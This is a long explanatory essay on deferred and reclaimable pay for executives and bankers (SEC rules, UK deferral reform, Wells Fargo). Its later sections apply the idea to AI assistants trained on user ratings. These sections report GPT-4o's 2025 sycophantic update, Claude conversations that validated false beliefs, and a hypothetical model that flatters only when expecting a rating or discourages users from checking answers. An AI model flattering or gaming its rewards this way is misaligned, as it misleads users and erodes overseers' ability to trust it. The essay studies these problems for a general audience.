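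It is less certain that companies will keep disclosing future vesting dates. PwC's *Section 122 Item 402(f)* explains that companies must currently give these dates in a footnote, or state each award's grant date and the standard vesting schedule. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) notes that the SEC's proposal would remove many compulsory footnotes, though companies would still have to disclose anything material. The new table would have columns for the terms of each award. If those terms include the vesting schedule, researchers could still work out how much will vest in each quarter. If companies gave only yearly totals, researchers would find it much harder to repeat the quarterly comparisons by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen.

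A separate proposal from May 2026 would let smaller listed companies stop publishing the tables of new grants and of shares that vested during the year, according to Troutman's *Appendix B Proxy Compensation Disclosure Obligations Under New Rules* (2026). They would still have to publish the table of outstanding awards, so researchers could see which awards were due to vest but would find it harder to check which awards had vested.

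The November proposal is not final, so the present rules remain in force. If the SEC published a final version in 2027, companies whose financial year matches the calendar year would first have to follow it in the documents they send shareholders before their 2029 annual meetings.

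## Deferred and reclaimable bonuses in banking

Boards usually decide how long executives wait for their pay, but in banking many governments have set a legal minimum. The rules also cover staff well below the top. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that they applied to 1,746 employees at Barclays, a British bank.

A bank employee can earn a bonus years before anyone knows whether the deal behind it was a good one. A new loan brings in fees and interest immediately, but defaults tend to come later. In *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay*, Inderst, Hoffmann and Opp (2014) modelled an employee who must both win business and vet it carefully. The bank soon sees how many loans the employee has made, but it discovers careless vetting only as borrowers stop paying. A bonus for new loans can therefore encourage careless vetting, just as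 Holmström and Milgrom's bonus for finishing a renovation early can encourage careless building work.

Trading can hide risk for even longer. Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. The bank collects $2 million a year in premiums but has a 10 percent chance each year of paying out $30 million, so it loses $1 million in an average year. The trader still has a 73 percent chance of reporting a profit three years in a row. If the bank immediately pays 10 percent of each year's profit as a bonus, the trader will probably collect $600,000 before any crash. If the bank holds the bonuses back, the trader may lose them, but nearly half of such traders would get through even seven years without a crash.

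### From international standard to law

On 25 September 2009, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, published standards for bankers' pay. The Board described pay as "one factor among many" behind the financial crisis that began in 2007 and wanted quick action before banks returned to their old practices.

FSB (2009) covered the pay of senior executives and other staff whose decisions materially affect a bank's risk. As a guide, banks should hold back 40 to 60 percent of these employees' bonuses, and more than 60 percent for the most senior, for at least three years. They could release the money during that time, but generally no faster than in equal yearly parts. More than half of the bonus should be in shares or something similar. If the bank or the employee's line of business did badly, the employee should lose money still held back.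 Staff also had to promise not to hedge against such losses.

The standards describe cancelling this unpaid money as clawing it back. British regulators call that malus, and use "clawback" only for reclaiming a bonus the banker has already received. A bank can cancel a future payment by itself, but may have to go to court to recover one it has already made.

The European Union turned the standards into law with a directive in 2010. Banks had to defer at least 40 percent of a risk-taker's bonus, or 60 percent of a particularly large one, for at least three to five years. A 2013 directive capped bonuses at 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent if shareholders agreed. A 2019 revision raised the minimum deferral period to four years, and to five for senior managers of significant banks.

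Britain started with the same minimums in 2010, and most of its banks chose three years. In 2016 its regulators raised the minimum to seven years for the most senior managers and five for certain other senior staff. *Measuring the effects of bank remuneration rules* (Sakalauskaite and Harris, 2022) explains that the regulators wanted the wait to better match the time that risks take to appear. Banks could also reclaim a bonus for seven years, or ten for some senior managers.

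### Why Britain shortened the wait

In October 2025 Britain cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered by the rules. PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025), from the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives several reasons. Most other countries with such rules require shorter waits, and the regulators wanted to make it easier for British banks to compete for staff. They also thought looser rules might encourage banks to pay less in salary, which the deferral rules do not cover, and more in bonuses, which a bank can cut in a bad year.

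The regulators had also examined how long it took to discover bad outcomes after the decisions that caused them. In recent years, about 70 percent had been discovered within four years but fewer than half within three, so the regulators rejected a bank's proposal for a three-year minimum. The figures include only problems that someone has found, so they may not yet include a bad decision that takes eight years to discover.

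Under a four-year rule, bankers can also receive most of their money well before four years have passed. The table shows the fastest payment that the old and new rules allow for a senior manager with a £1 million bonus. It excludes the extra months for which the manager must hold some shares.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deferred | £600,000 | £468,000 |
| Payments | £120,000 a year in years 3 to 7 | £117,000 a year in years 1 to 4 |
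| Average wait for the whole bonus | 3 years | 1.2 years |

The amount deferred fell because the 60 percent rate now applies only to the part of a bonus above £660,000, and a 40 percent rate applies below that. The change in timing matters more, because after three years, when fewer than half of the bad outcomes have emerged, the bank may already have paid out all but £117,000 of the bonus.

The regulators accept that more problems could emerge after bonuses have been paid. They expect banks to stop payments to anyone under investigation, and note that a bank can also reduce later bonuses for an earlier failure. The clawback rules also remain in force. But a bank has no later bonuses to reduce once an employee has left, and reclaiming old ones is harder.

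### The American rules

The United States has no general deferral rule for banks. Section 956 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires federal regulators to ban bonus plans that encourage inappropriate risks at financial institutions. The regulators proposed a rule in 2011 and a more detailed one in 2016. The 2016 version would have made the largest institutions defer 60 percent of senior executives' incentive pay for at least four years, and allowed clawback for seven years after vesting. Some of the agencies, not including the Federal Reserve, proposed it again in 2024, but the rule is still not final. Even without a rule, by 2011 senior executives at the largest American banks had on average more than 60 percent of their incentive pay deferred.

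In October 2022, the SEC did finish a clawback rule, which covers listed companies in every industry. When a company has to correct its past accounts, it must recover any bonus pay that its executives would not have earned on the corrected figures. The rule applies to the three financial years before the correction became necessary, even if the executives did nothing wrong. For example, if a chief executive received 5 percent of a reported profit of $100 million and the corrected profit is $80 million, the company must recover $1 million.

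The rule applies to a banker who earned a bonus on bad loans only if the banker is a senior executive and the bank's accounts were wrong. If the bank recorded the loans correctly and they failed later, it does not have to correct its accounts.

### Waiting reveals more but costs more

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp developed a theory of how banks respond to compulsory deferral of bonuses. In their theory, bankers take too much risk because shareholders want them to, whereas most of the earlier cases concerned agents who might act against shareholders' interests. When lenders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, they charge it too little for the risk. Shareholders then keep the gains from risky business while taxpayers bear part of the losses. This problem is closer to what Roe calls harm to outsiders than to short-termism at the shareholders' expense.

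In the full model, from a discussion paper by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), a banker chooses how carefully to manage risk. Nobody else can see this choice, but more care makes the bank less likely to fail in every later year. The bank promises to pay the banker a bonus only if it survives until a chosen date. Survival to a later date is better evidence of care, because a carelessly managed bank is less likely to last that long.

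Deferring a bonus is expensive for the bank if the banker discounts future money more heavily than the bank does. Suppose the banker's discount rate is 10 percent a year and the bank's is 5 percent. To be worth 100 to the banker today, a bonus due in four years must be about 146, which costs the bank about 120 in today's money. A bonus due in seven years must be about 195, which costs the bank about 138.

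When the banker has no better offer elsewhere, the cost to the bank of motivating a level of care *a* is

W(a) = [c′(a) / I(T)] · e^(d·T).

T is the number of years until payment, and c′(a) is the cost to the banker of taking slightly more care. I(T) measures how strongly survival until T indicates that the banker took care, and d is the gap between the banker's discount rate and the bank's. The first part of the formula, the value the bonus must have for the banker, falls as the evidence improves. The second part rises with every year of waiting. The bank does best to delay payment until another year of evidence would save it less than the extra delay would cost.

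### How a longer wait can raise risk

The table applies this to an invented bank that can motivate a banker to take either high or modest care. Motivating high care always requires a bonus worth twice as much to the banker as motivating modest care. The evidence improves a lot between the third and fourth years, but only a little after that. Costs are in today's money, calculated with the same two discount rates.

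| Years until payment | Value to the banker of the bonus for high care | Cost to the bank of high care | Cost to the bank of modest care | Extra cost of high care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 150 | 172 | 86 | 86 |
| 4 | 100 | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 95 | 132 | 66 | 66 |

If the bank is free to choose, it pays bonuses after four years, when either level of care is cheapest to motivate. Suppose high care is worth 63 more to shareholders than modest care, so they will pay the extra 60 it costs. If a regulator then imposes a seven-year wait, the extra cost rises to 66, and the bank switches to the smaller bonus and modest care. The rule has made the bank riskier, even though bonuses now depend on seven years of survival. High care might be worth 150 to the public as a whole, but shareholders do not count losses that fall on taxpayers.

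The delay reduces care here because it adds the most to the cost of large bonuses, and the bank needs a large bonus to motivate high care. In the model, a long enough compulsory wait always reduces care. A wait slightly longer than the bank would have chosen can raise or lower care, depending on how the evidence arrives.

A moderate minimum deferral period works more reliably for bankers with good offers elsewhere. Suppose competition forces the bank to offer a package worth 100 to the banker, whatever level of care it wants. The cheapest way to get more care is to make the banker wait longer for a package still worth 100 to him or her. Modest care might take a three-year wait and cost the bank about 115, while high care might take a four-year wait and cost about 120. With a four-year minimum, high care still costs about 120. But a bank that wants only modest care must now pay a smaller bonus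 after four years and make up the difference in salary, which costs slightly more than 115. Modest care now saves the bank less, so some banks will switch to high care.

In this model, a rule allowing clawback of bonuses adds nothing to a deferral rule, because a bank that fails before the payment date already cancels the bonus. When the bank has to match an outside offer, it can also move pay into salary, which the clawback rule does not cover. Clawback would have more effect if it covered salaries too.

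Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that regulators should first make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank. Shareholders with more to lose will want their staff to be careful, and they know better than a regulator how to design pay that encourages care. The model leaves out a great deal, including cases where shareholders cannot control their executives. If executives set their own pay, making them wait for their bonuses might help shareholders as well as the public.

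### How regulated banks responded

Britain's 2016 rule change made some bankers wait longer for their deferred bonuses, but not others at the same banks. Sakalauskaite and Harris used a difference-in-differences method to compare 298 bankers who had to wait longer with 480 who did not. Between 2015 and 2016, average total pay rose by 8.9 percent for those with the longer wait and 6.8 percent for the others. This fits the theory that banks must pay people more to wait.

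The cost of delay alone probably does not explain the gap. Most of the first group moved from about three years to five. At a discount rate of 4 percent, deferred money is worth about 3.5 percent less when spread over five years than over three. For someone who receives half their pay as a bonus and has half of that deferred, the loss is less than 1 percent of total pay. The bankers may also have wanted compensation for the greater risk of losing the money. But the rule covered the most senior staff, and some may have been promoted that year. Those moved to seven years, whose pay rose by 13.6 percent, took on new legal responsibilities at the same time.

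Banks also reduced the effect of the rule by deferring a slightly smaller share of the affected bankers' bonuses, although these bankers waited longer for the deferred part. Before the change, the share deferred exceeded the legal minimum by an average of 4.7 percent of the bonus. A year later, this excess had fallen to 2.2 percent. It fell much less for the other group, from 4.5 to 3.5 percent.

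The bonus cap had a similar side effect. When a banker's bonus came close to the limit of 200 percent of fixed pay, the bank raised the banker's fixed pay the next year by about 5 percent more than that of comparable colleagues. The banker's total pay did not grow noticeably more slowly than theirs. The cap thus moved money from bonuses, which a bank can cancel or reclaim, into fixed pay, which it cannot. Only about 4 percent of the bankers were that close to the limit.

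None of this shows whether bankers became more careful. Kleymenova and Tuna (2021), in *Regulation of Compensation and Systemic Risk*, studied the pay rules Britain introduced in 2010. Afterwards, systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one company spreads through the financial system, rose less at banks than at other British companies. More bank chief executives also left without being forced out. However, De Angelis, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Unlimiting Bankers’ Incentive Pay on Bank’s Risk Profile*, point out that this difference in banks' favour disappears when one compares British banks with European or American ones. Governments were also tightening many other banking rules in those years, so the effect of the pay rules is hard to isolate.

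Evidence from the financial crisis is mixed. Kolasinski and Yang (2018), cited by De Angelis and colleagues, found that American financial companies whose chief executives could cash out their shares sooner held more subprime loans (loans to borrowers with poor credit) and were more likely to get into financial trouble. But Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that chief executives' short-term incentives affected how banks performed in the crisis.

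De Angelis and colleagues studied the end of the British bonus cap in October 2023, comparing British banks with EU banks that still had one. British banks' risk of extreme losses did not rise, but they borrowed more, and their share prices became about 16 percent more sensitive to market movements. Their senior managers' total pay rose by about 17 percent relative to the EU banks in 2024, the only year of pay data available after the change. The deferral rules stayed in force throughout, so the results concern the size of bonuses rather than their deferral.

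### Laboratory tests of malus and bonus caps

*How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?* (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment on how people respond to different bonus rules when nothing else changes. Participants first invested an imaginary inheritance in one of six assets. They then invested for an imaginary bank and could earn a real cash bonus under one of three randomly assigned schemes. One group earned a share of any profit, a second earned the same share up to a cap, and a third lost the bonus if the investment failed in the following period. The third scheme imitates malus, but the experiment did not test clawback.

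People on the plain profit share took more risk with the bank's money than with their own inheritance, and they chose high-risk assets more often than those with a cap or malus. The cap also seems to have discouraged effort. When participants could do sums to uncover more investments, nearly 20 percent of the capped group did not attempt any, compared with 9 percent of the profit-share group and 7 percent of the malus group.

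The researchers then paid a bonus only if the return beat a high target. All three groups took more risk, and the differences between them were no longer statistically significant. This response is sensible because, if the target is 5, a safe asset that returns 2 earns no bonus, so even someone who might lose the bonus later has to take risks to get one.

In a second experiment, with 253 participants, Harris, Tanaka and Soane found that competition had a similar effect. Caps and malus reduced risk-taking much less when participants had to beat their peers to earn a bonus. Participants took less risk when the bonus also required their team to avoid a loss. The stakes in both experiments were tiny by banking standards, but the results show how a bank could follow a deferral rule and still encourage gambling.

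A bank can also undo the effect of clawback by paying a bonus that grows faster than the return. *Does the bonus cap work?* (Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka, 2023) describes a model by Thanassoulis and Tanaka (2018) in which banks do this. Suppose a safe trade always gains 10, while a risky one gains 18 half the time and otherwise makes a loss. With a 10 percent bonus that the bank reclaims after a loss, the banker expects 1 from the safe trade and 0.9 from the risky one. If doubling the gain instead quadruples the bonus, the banker still expects 1 from the safe trade but about 1.6 from the risky one, and so prefers the risky trade even though the clawback rule has not changed.

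### Clawback at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo reclaimed pay on an unusually large scale after its sales targets led staff to open accounts that customers did not want. Branch staff had needed sales to earn bonuses and keep their jobs, and executives had cited the average number of products per household to investors as a sign of the bank's success.

The full extent of the problem took years to emerge. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the sales pressure in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. By the time the bank settled with the city and federal regulators in September 2016, it had dismissed about 5,300 employees over the sales practices. The bank first estimated that staff might have opened about 2 million accounts without permission, then raised the estimate to 3.5 million in August 2017 after reviewing a longer period. In 2020 it agreed to pay another $3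 billion to end federal investigations.

The board began taking pay from its top executives in late September 2016, and took more after its independent directors finished an investigation in April 2017. John Stumpf, the chief executive, and Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, lost the most.

| | Shares and options cancelled | Pay already received and taken back |
|---|---|---|
| Stumpf | About $41 million | About $28 million |
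| Tolstedt | About $66 million | None |

Together with cuts to other executives' pay, the total came to more than $180 million. About four-fifths of what Stumpf and Tolstedt lost was shares they could not yet sell or options they had not yet exercised, so the bank could simply cancel them. The $28 million came from shares the bank had granted Stumpf in 2013 and paid out in March 2016, six months before the settlement.

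The SEC's later clawback rule would probably not have required any of this, because the unwanted accounts brought in so little money that the bank did not have to restate its past profits. The board could act because the bank's own pay policies let it punish misconduct and failures of oversight.

Deferred pay did not prevent the scandal either. Stumpf and Tolstedt had tens of millions of dollars at stake while branch staff were opening the accounts. That gave them a reason to stop the practice only if they understood how widespread it was and expected it to come out. The branch staff had much less deferred pay to lose, and risked their jobs if they missed their product sales targets. The bank dropped those targets in October 2016.

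## AI assistants rated at the end of the conversation

A bank can hold back a bonus until a loan has had time to go bad, but people who use an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude usually judge its answer before acting on it. They press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or choose the better of two answers, and the developer can use these preference ratings to train the assistant's next version.

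Suppose someone asks two AI assistants whether to leave a steady job and open a café. One praises the plan, and the other points out that the person's savings would cover only five months of losses. The person may well rate the praise higher that evening, but will need a year or more to find out which answer was more useful. They may also come to care whether they understood the risks and made up their own mind, even if the café does well.

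A rating at the end of the conversation is often good enough. Someone who asks for a shorter version of an email can see immediately whether the new one is shorter and still clear. These ratings are a problem mainly for advice, because the user can judge its tone right away but its substance only later.

### How ratings change the assistant

Developers start with a language model that has learned from a very large collection of text. A common next step, as Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, explain, is to train a preference model, a separate model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In its usual form it gives each answer a score, r, and predicts that a person will choose answer A over answer B with probability

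P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

The prediction is 50 percent if the two scores are equal and about 73 percent if A scores one point more than B. The developers adjust the preference model until its predictions fit people's choices. The model can then score answers that nobody has read.

The assistant next writes answers to many prompts, and the preference model scores them. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the assistant will learn to agree with people more often, even if no developer intended it. Researchers call this sycophancy.

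Ratings are only one part of current training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company also considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether they follow its Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar document, its constitution. Sharma and colleagues note that developers often generate training examples from such documents, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

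Correctness is easiest to reward when a computer can check the result, as with a sum or a program that has to pass a set of tests, because flattery doesn't affect the score. But these checks can miss later problems, since a program may pass its tests today and be hard to maintain in two years. A computer can't check whether the advice about the café was good. A written principle can require the assistant to consider the user's long-term interests, but during training a person or model still has to judge whether an answer does so, without knowing how things turned out.

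### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million users a week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

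Within days, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In a longer account in May, it explained that it had combined several training changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. It had also added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

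A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that a candid answer scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval.

| Weight on users' approval | Total for the candid answer | Total for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 20 percent | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 30 percent | 0.67 | 0.69 |

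When user approval has a weight of 30 percent, training favours flattery, even though the main signal still counts for more than twice as much. The main signal scores the candid answer only slightly higher, so a strong preference among users for the flattering answer outweighs it. Approval therefore has the most influence on questions where the other signals score the answers about the same, which probably include requests for personal advice.

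Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which don't involve real users, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

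The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the problem because the results it measured included thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had trained the model to earn more of. OpenAI then took users' approval as evidence that the training had worked. A board would make the same mistake if it paid a manager for this quarter's profit and then used that profit to check for short-termism. The testers' impressions were a different kind of evidence, but they were harder to measure, so OpenAI gave them less weight, much as one would expect from Holmström and Milgrom's theory of measured and unmeasured work.

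Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release, and would block a release if the model behaved badly, even if A/B tests looked good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some versions early. In its first statement it had also promised to revise how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't explain in either account how it would measure that.

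The episode is good evidence that rewarding approval can make a model behave in ways its developer doesn't want, though OpenAI made several changes at once and did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It is weaker evidence of lasting harm, since the company withdrew the update within days. It also partly supports the use of early feedback, because user feedback after the full release was among the signals OpenAI was monitoring when it recognised the problem. A smaller shift towards pleasing answers might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

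### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the research group ACS analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations that might leave people worse off in ways they would not notice at the time.

The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each. For example, a conversation has severe potential to distort beliefs if Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It has severe potential to distort actions if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. A user who relies on an assistant for something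 they could once do alone does not count as disempowered for that reason alone, just as someone who relies on satellite navigation does not.

Only Claude models read the conversations. A small one filtered out those with little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". When the researchers compared its ratings with human ones on a test set, more than 95 percent were within one level. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all those that people had not rated "severe". The researchers warn against treating the rates as precise.

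Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe forms of the other two kinds were rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. If people held 100 million conversations a day with an assistant like this, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

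The risk varied widely by subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, as did about 5 percent of those about health and wellness. For software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use, the figure was below 1 percent. Users also have to wait longest to learn whether personal advice was any good.

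Claude seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, it agreed too readily with what the user believed, or it claimed to know things nobody could know, such as what a partner was thinking. Users usually asked for such replies, wanting to hear whether they were in the right or exactly what to write to someone they were dating, and they rarely pushed back.

### Higher ratings and later regret

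Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations did on average. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't simply due to users giving friendlier ratings in conversations about relationships.

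Ratings were lower when users had already begun to feel the consequences. The researchers looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user returning to the conversation to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. In the main sample, about one conversation in 5,600 had signs that a user had acted against their own values. Among the rated conversations, those with such signs got far fewer thumbs-up than average. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many then told Claude that they regretted it, that the words had not felt like their own, or that they should have trusted their intuition.

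But the ratings stayed above average when users had come to hold a false belief. About one conversation in 2,100 in the main sample had signs of this, and some of these users had ended relationships or confronted people they believed were conspiring against them. Most still held the belief. A later rating would therefore reveal the regretted message but might miss the false belief, because the user still would not know anything had gone wrong.

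The low ratings after regret are partly a result of the method. The researchers identified many of these cases by the user's complaints, and people who complain are likely to press thumbs-down. The high ratings for the other conversations are more informative, because the definition of disempowerment potential does not require the user to be pleased.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would favour disempowering answers. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite such answers and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. A preference model trained to score helpful, honest and harmless answers highly then picked the best answer from increasingly large samples. If it favoured disempowering answers, their share of its picks should have risen as the samples grew, but the share hardly rose or fell.

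This is better than the users' ratings would suggest, since users rated such conversations more highly. But in the invented example above, users' approval easily outweighed a main signal with only a weak preference. A preference model that is close to neutral on these prompts would likewise do little to counter raw thumbs-up ratings if a developer added them to the reward. The result may not hold in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult prompts and the model that classified the answers was sometimes inconsistent.

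### What a transcript leaves out

Short-termism, as defined in the first section, leaves the principal worse off. The ratings show that users liked conversations which a model judged risky, but not that they ended up worse off. Some may have wanted to hand over a decision and been right to do so. For example, a shy person might use a script for a first message and be glad of it a year later. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could reflect a real human wish to defer to others.

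Each transcript also covers a single conversation. A user who follows bad advice may never return to report what happened, so the researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably too low. They don't know what the same users would have done without Claude. Someone in a crisis might have made an equally bad decision after talking to a friend. The researchers also don't know how those users would have rated a more cautious answer.

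The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose during the year the researchers studied, especially after May 2025. Training on approval could have caused the rise, but so could a change in who gave ratings or users becoming more willing to discuss personal problems. The researchers could not separate these explanations.

### Studies that followed users for longer

Randomised trials with later follow-up can fill some of these gaps. Sharma and colleagues cite two from 2025, by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues and by Lennart Luettgau and colleagues, on the psychological effects of sustained AI use. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to users' well-being. According to the title of Luettgau's paper, people readily follow personal advice from AI. If people act on advice and feel no better for it, their willingness to follow it is a poor measure of its value.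 However, finding no benefit does not show that the advice was harmful, and advice can improve someone's finances or health without making them feel happier.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with AI over two weeks, and prompted them to reconsider some of those ratings after a related event, such as a booking confirmation. When participants changed their rating of how far they trusted an answer, they mostly lowered it, often because they had checked the answer against other sources. With only eight participants, these results do little more than suggest that the question deserves a larger study.

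None of these studies isolates the effect of using early approval to train an assistant. A trial could do so by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of an assistant, identical except that only one was trained on thumbs-up ratings. Months later, researchers would ask both groups how their decisions had turned out. Developers already assign users different versions in A/B tests, so the main additional requirement would be waiting to follow up.

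### The developer's own horizon

The company that trains an assistant is an agent too. It works for its users, who want good advice, and for its shareholders, who also want profit. How much weight it gives to users' immediate approval depends partly on how soon it needs results.

Developers can also measure how much people use an assistant. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that its A/B tests consider "usage patterns" as well as ratings, but it did not specify which patterns. They could include how long people talk to ChatGPT or whether they return the following week. OpenAI described usage patterns as a way to test new versions and did not list them among its training rewards. But if a company repeatedly tests several versions and releases the one people use most, its assistant will gradually become better at getting people to use it, even if usage is never a training reward.

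Whether users return next month is in some ways a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, because a user who gets bad advice may leave. But a user can also return out of dependence. Sharma and colleagues describe a group of people who consulted Claude compulsively, in conversations of 40 to more than 300 exchanges, about matters as small as whether to shower or eat first. By most measures of usage, these people would appear to be among the company's most satisfied customers.

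Developers that list their shares may face the pressures described in the sections on company managers. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and the listing raised $81.3 billion, a record according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Companies must describe the main risks to investors before they list, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic used more than 90 pages to do so. The company acknowledged that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mills connects this to short-term pressure, arguing that investors' demand for models better than competitors' could increasingly conflict with the company's safety commitments.

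The same filing describes a financial pressure that does not depend on the share price. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, while its customers can cut back fairly quickly. Anthropic therefore needs people to keep using its products this year, which gives it a reason to care how much they enjoy each conversation.

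Anthropic has some protection against impatient shareholders. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of the people it affects and with its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can elect most of the board. A company set up by the founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

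In Stein's model, these arrangements mainly remove the fear of a hostile takeover, which is one reason managers care about today's share price. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the law professor Stavros Gadinis, who argues that Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that its directors would have had to sell even if they had distrusted him, and that the public benefit form exists to avoid this. Managers still have other reasons to care about the price. The company may want to sell more shares to pay for computing. The founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but they could still want a high price when they sell their shares.

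The public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide freedom to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Its revenue gets attention every quarter. Mowshowitz reports that revenue rose by 45 percent in the third quarter of 2026. He estimates from prediction markets that the company's expected value still fell by about 4 percent on the news, which suggests that investors were already reacting to a single quarter before the shares were listed. Anthropic has been public for only a few weeks, so it is still unknown whether the listing will change how it trains Claude.

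### Learned habits and deliberate calculation

A chief executive whose shares vest in June knows the date and can plan for it, but the training described above can teach an assistant to flatter people even if it doesn't know that anyone will rate its answers. Flattering answers score well, so training makes them more common, and the assistant may go on flattering people in conversations that nobody rates. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update fits this explanation, and nothing in it suggests that the model was trying to obtain a reward.

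An agent that weighed its own future reward might instead flatter people only when it expected a rating, or discourage them from checking its answer elsewhere before they gave one. Training could conceivably produce such a system, because a model that can work out what its raters want should score well. Researchers could test for this by telling a model in some conversations that the user will rate its answer, and in others that nobody will. A model that flatters out of learned habit should do so about equally in both, while one that calculates its reward should be more candid when it expects no rating.

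This difference affects which remedies from finance carry over to assistants. Deferring executives' pay works mainly by changing what they expect, and an assistant with a learned habit has no expectations to change. Delaying its ratings would help only if the later ratings were better informed, as they were for the users who regretted sending Claude's messages. Unlike executives, an assistant needs no extra pay for waiting, so the main drawback is that the developer has to wait longer before it can improve its product.

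## Judging AI assistants by later outcomes

People could judge the café advice better after a year, but a developer would need thousands of such judgements and would have to wait a year for each. Hindsight feedback is a judgement that someone gives after seeing the real or simulated consequences of an answer. It is the closest counterpart to judging a fund manager over a longer period, and simulating the consequences removes the wait.

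### Simulating the outcome before the rating

When people rate an assistant's advice at the end of a conversation, their rating partly depends on how well they expect the advice to turn out. The assistant can influence that expectation, so it can earn a better rating by making people too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate the advice. The name stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, where reinforcement learning is training that makes a program more likely to repeat actions that score well.

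They define the benefit to the user as

U = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …,

where each r is the benefit in one period after the conversation, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later periods less weight. The foresight value of a conversation is the average U that the user expects when it ends. The hindsight value is the average U that a separate model of the world predicts without having seen the conversation. Suppose the right television is worth 1 to a customer and the wrong one −1. If the assistant has made the customer 95 percent sure that a set has the feature they need, the foresight value is 0.9. If the set lacks the feature, the hindsight value is −1.

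Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly on shopping advice. Their assistant could see the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. Another language model played the customer, who needed one of the features. The customer talked to the assistants of two shops and decided what to buy, if anything. After learning whether its purchases had the feature, it chose the shop with the better service. Training made the assistant more likely to answer like the preferred shop's assistant. For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on choices the customer made before learning whether its purchases had the feature.

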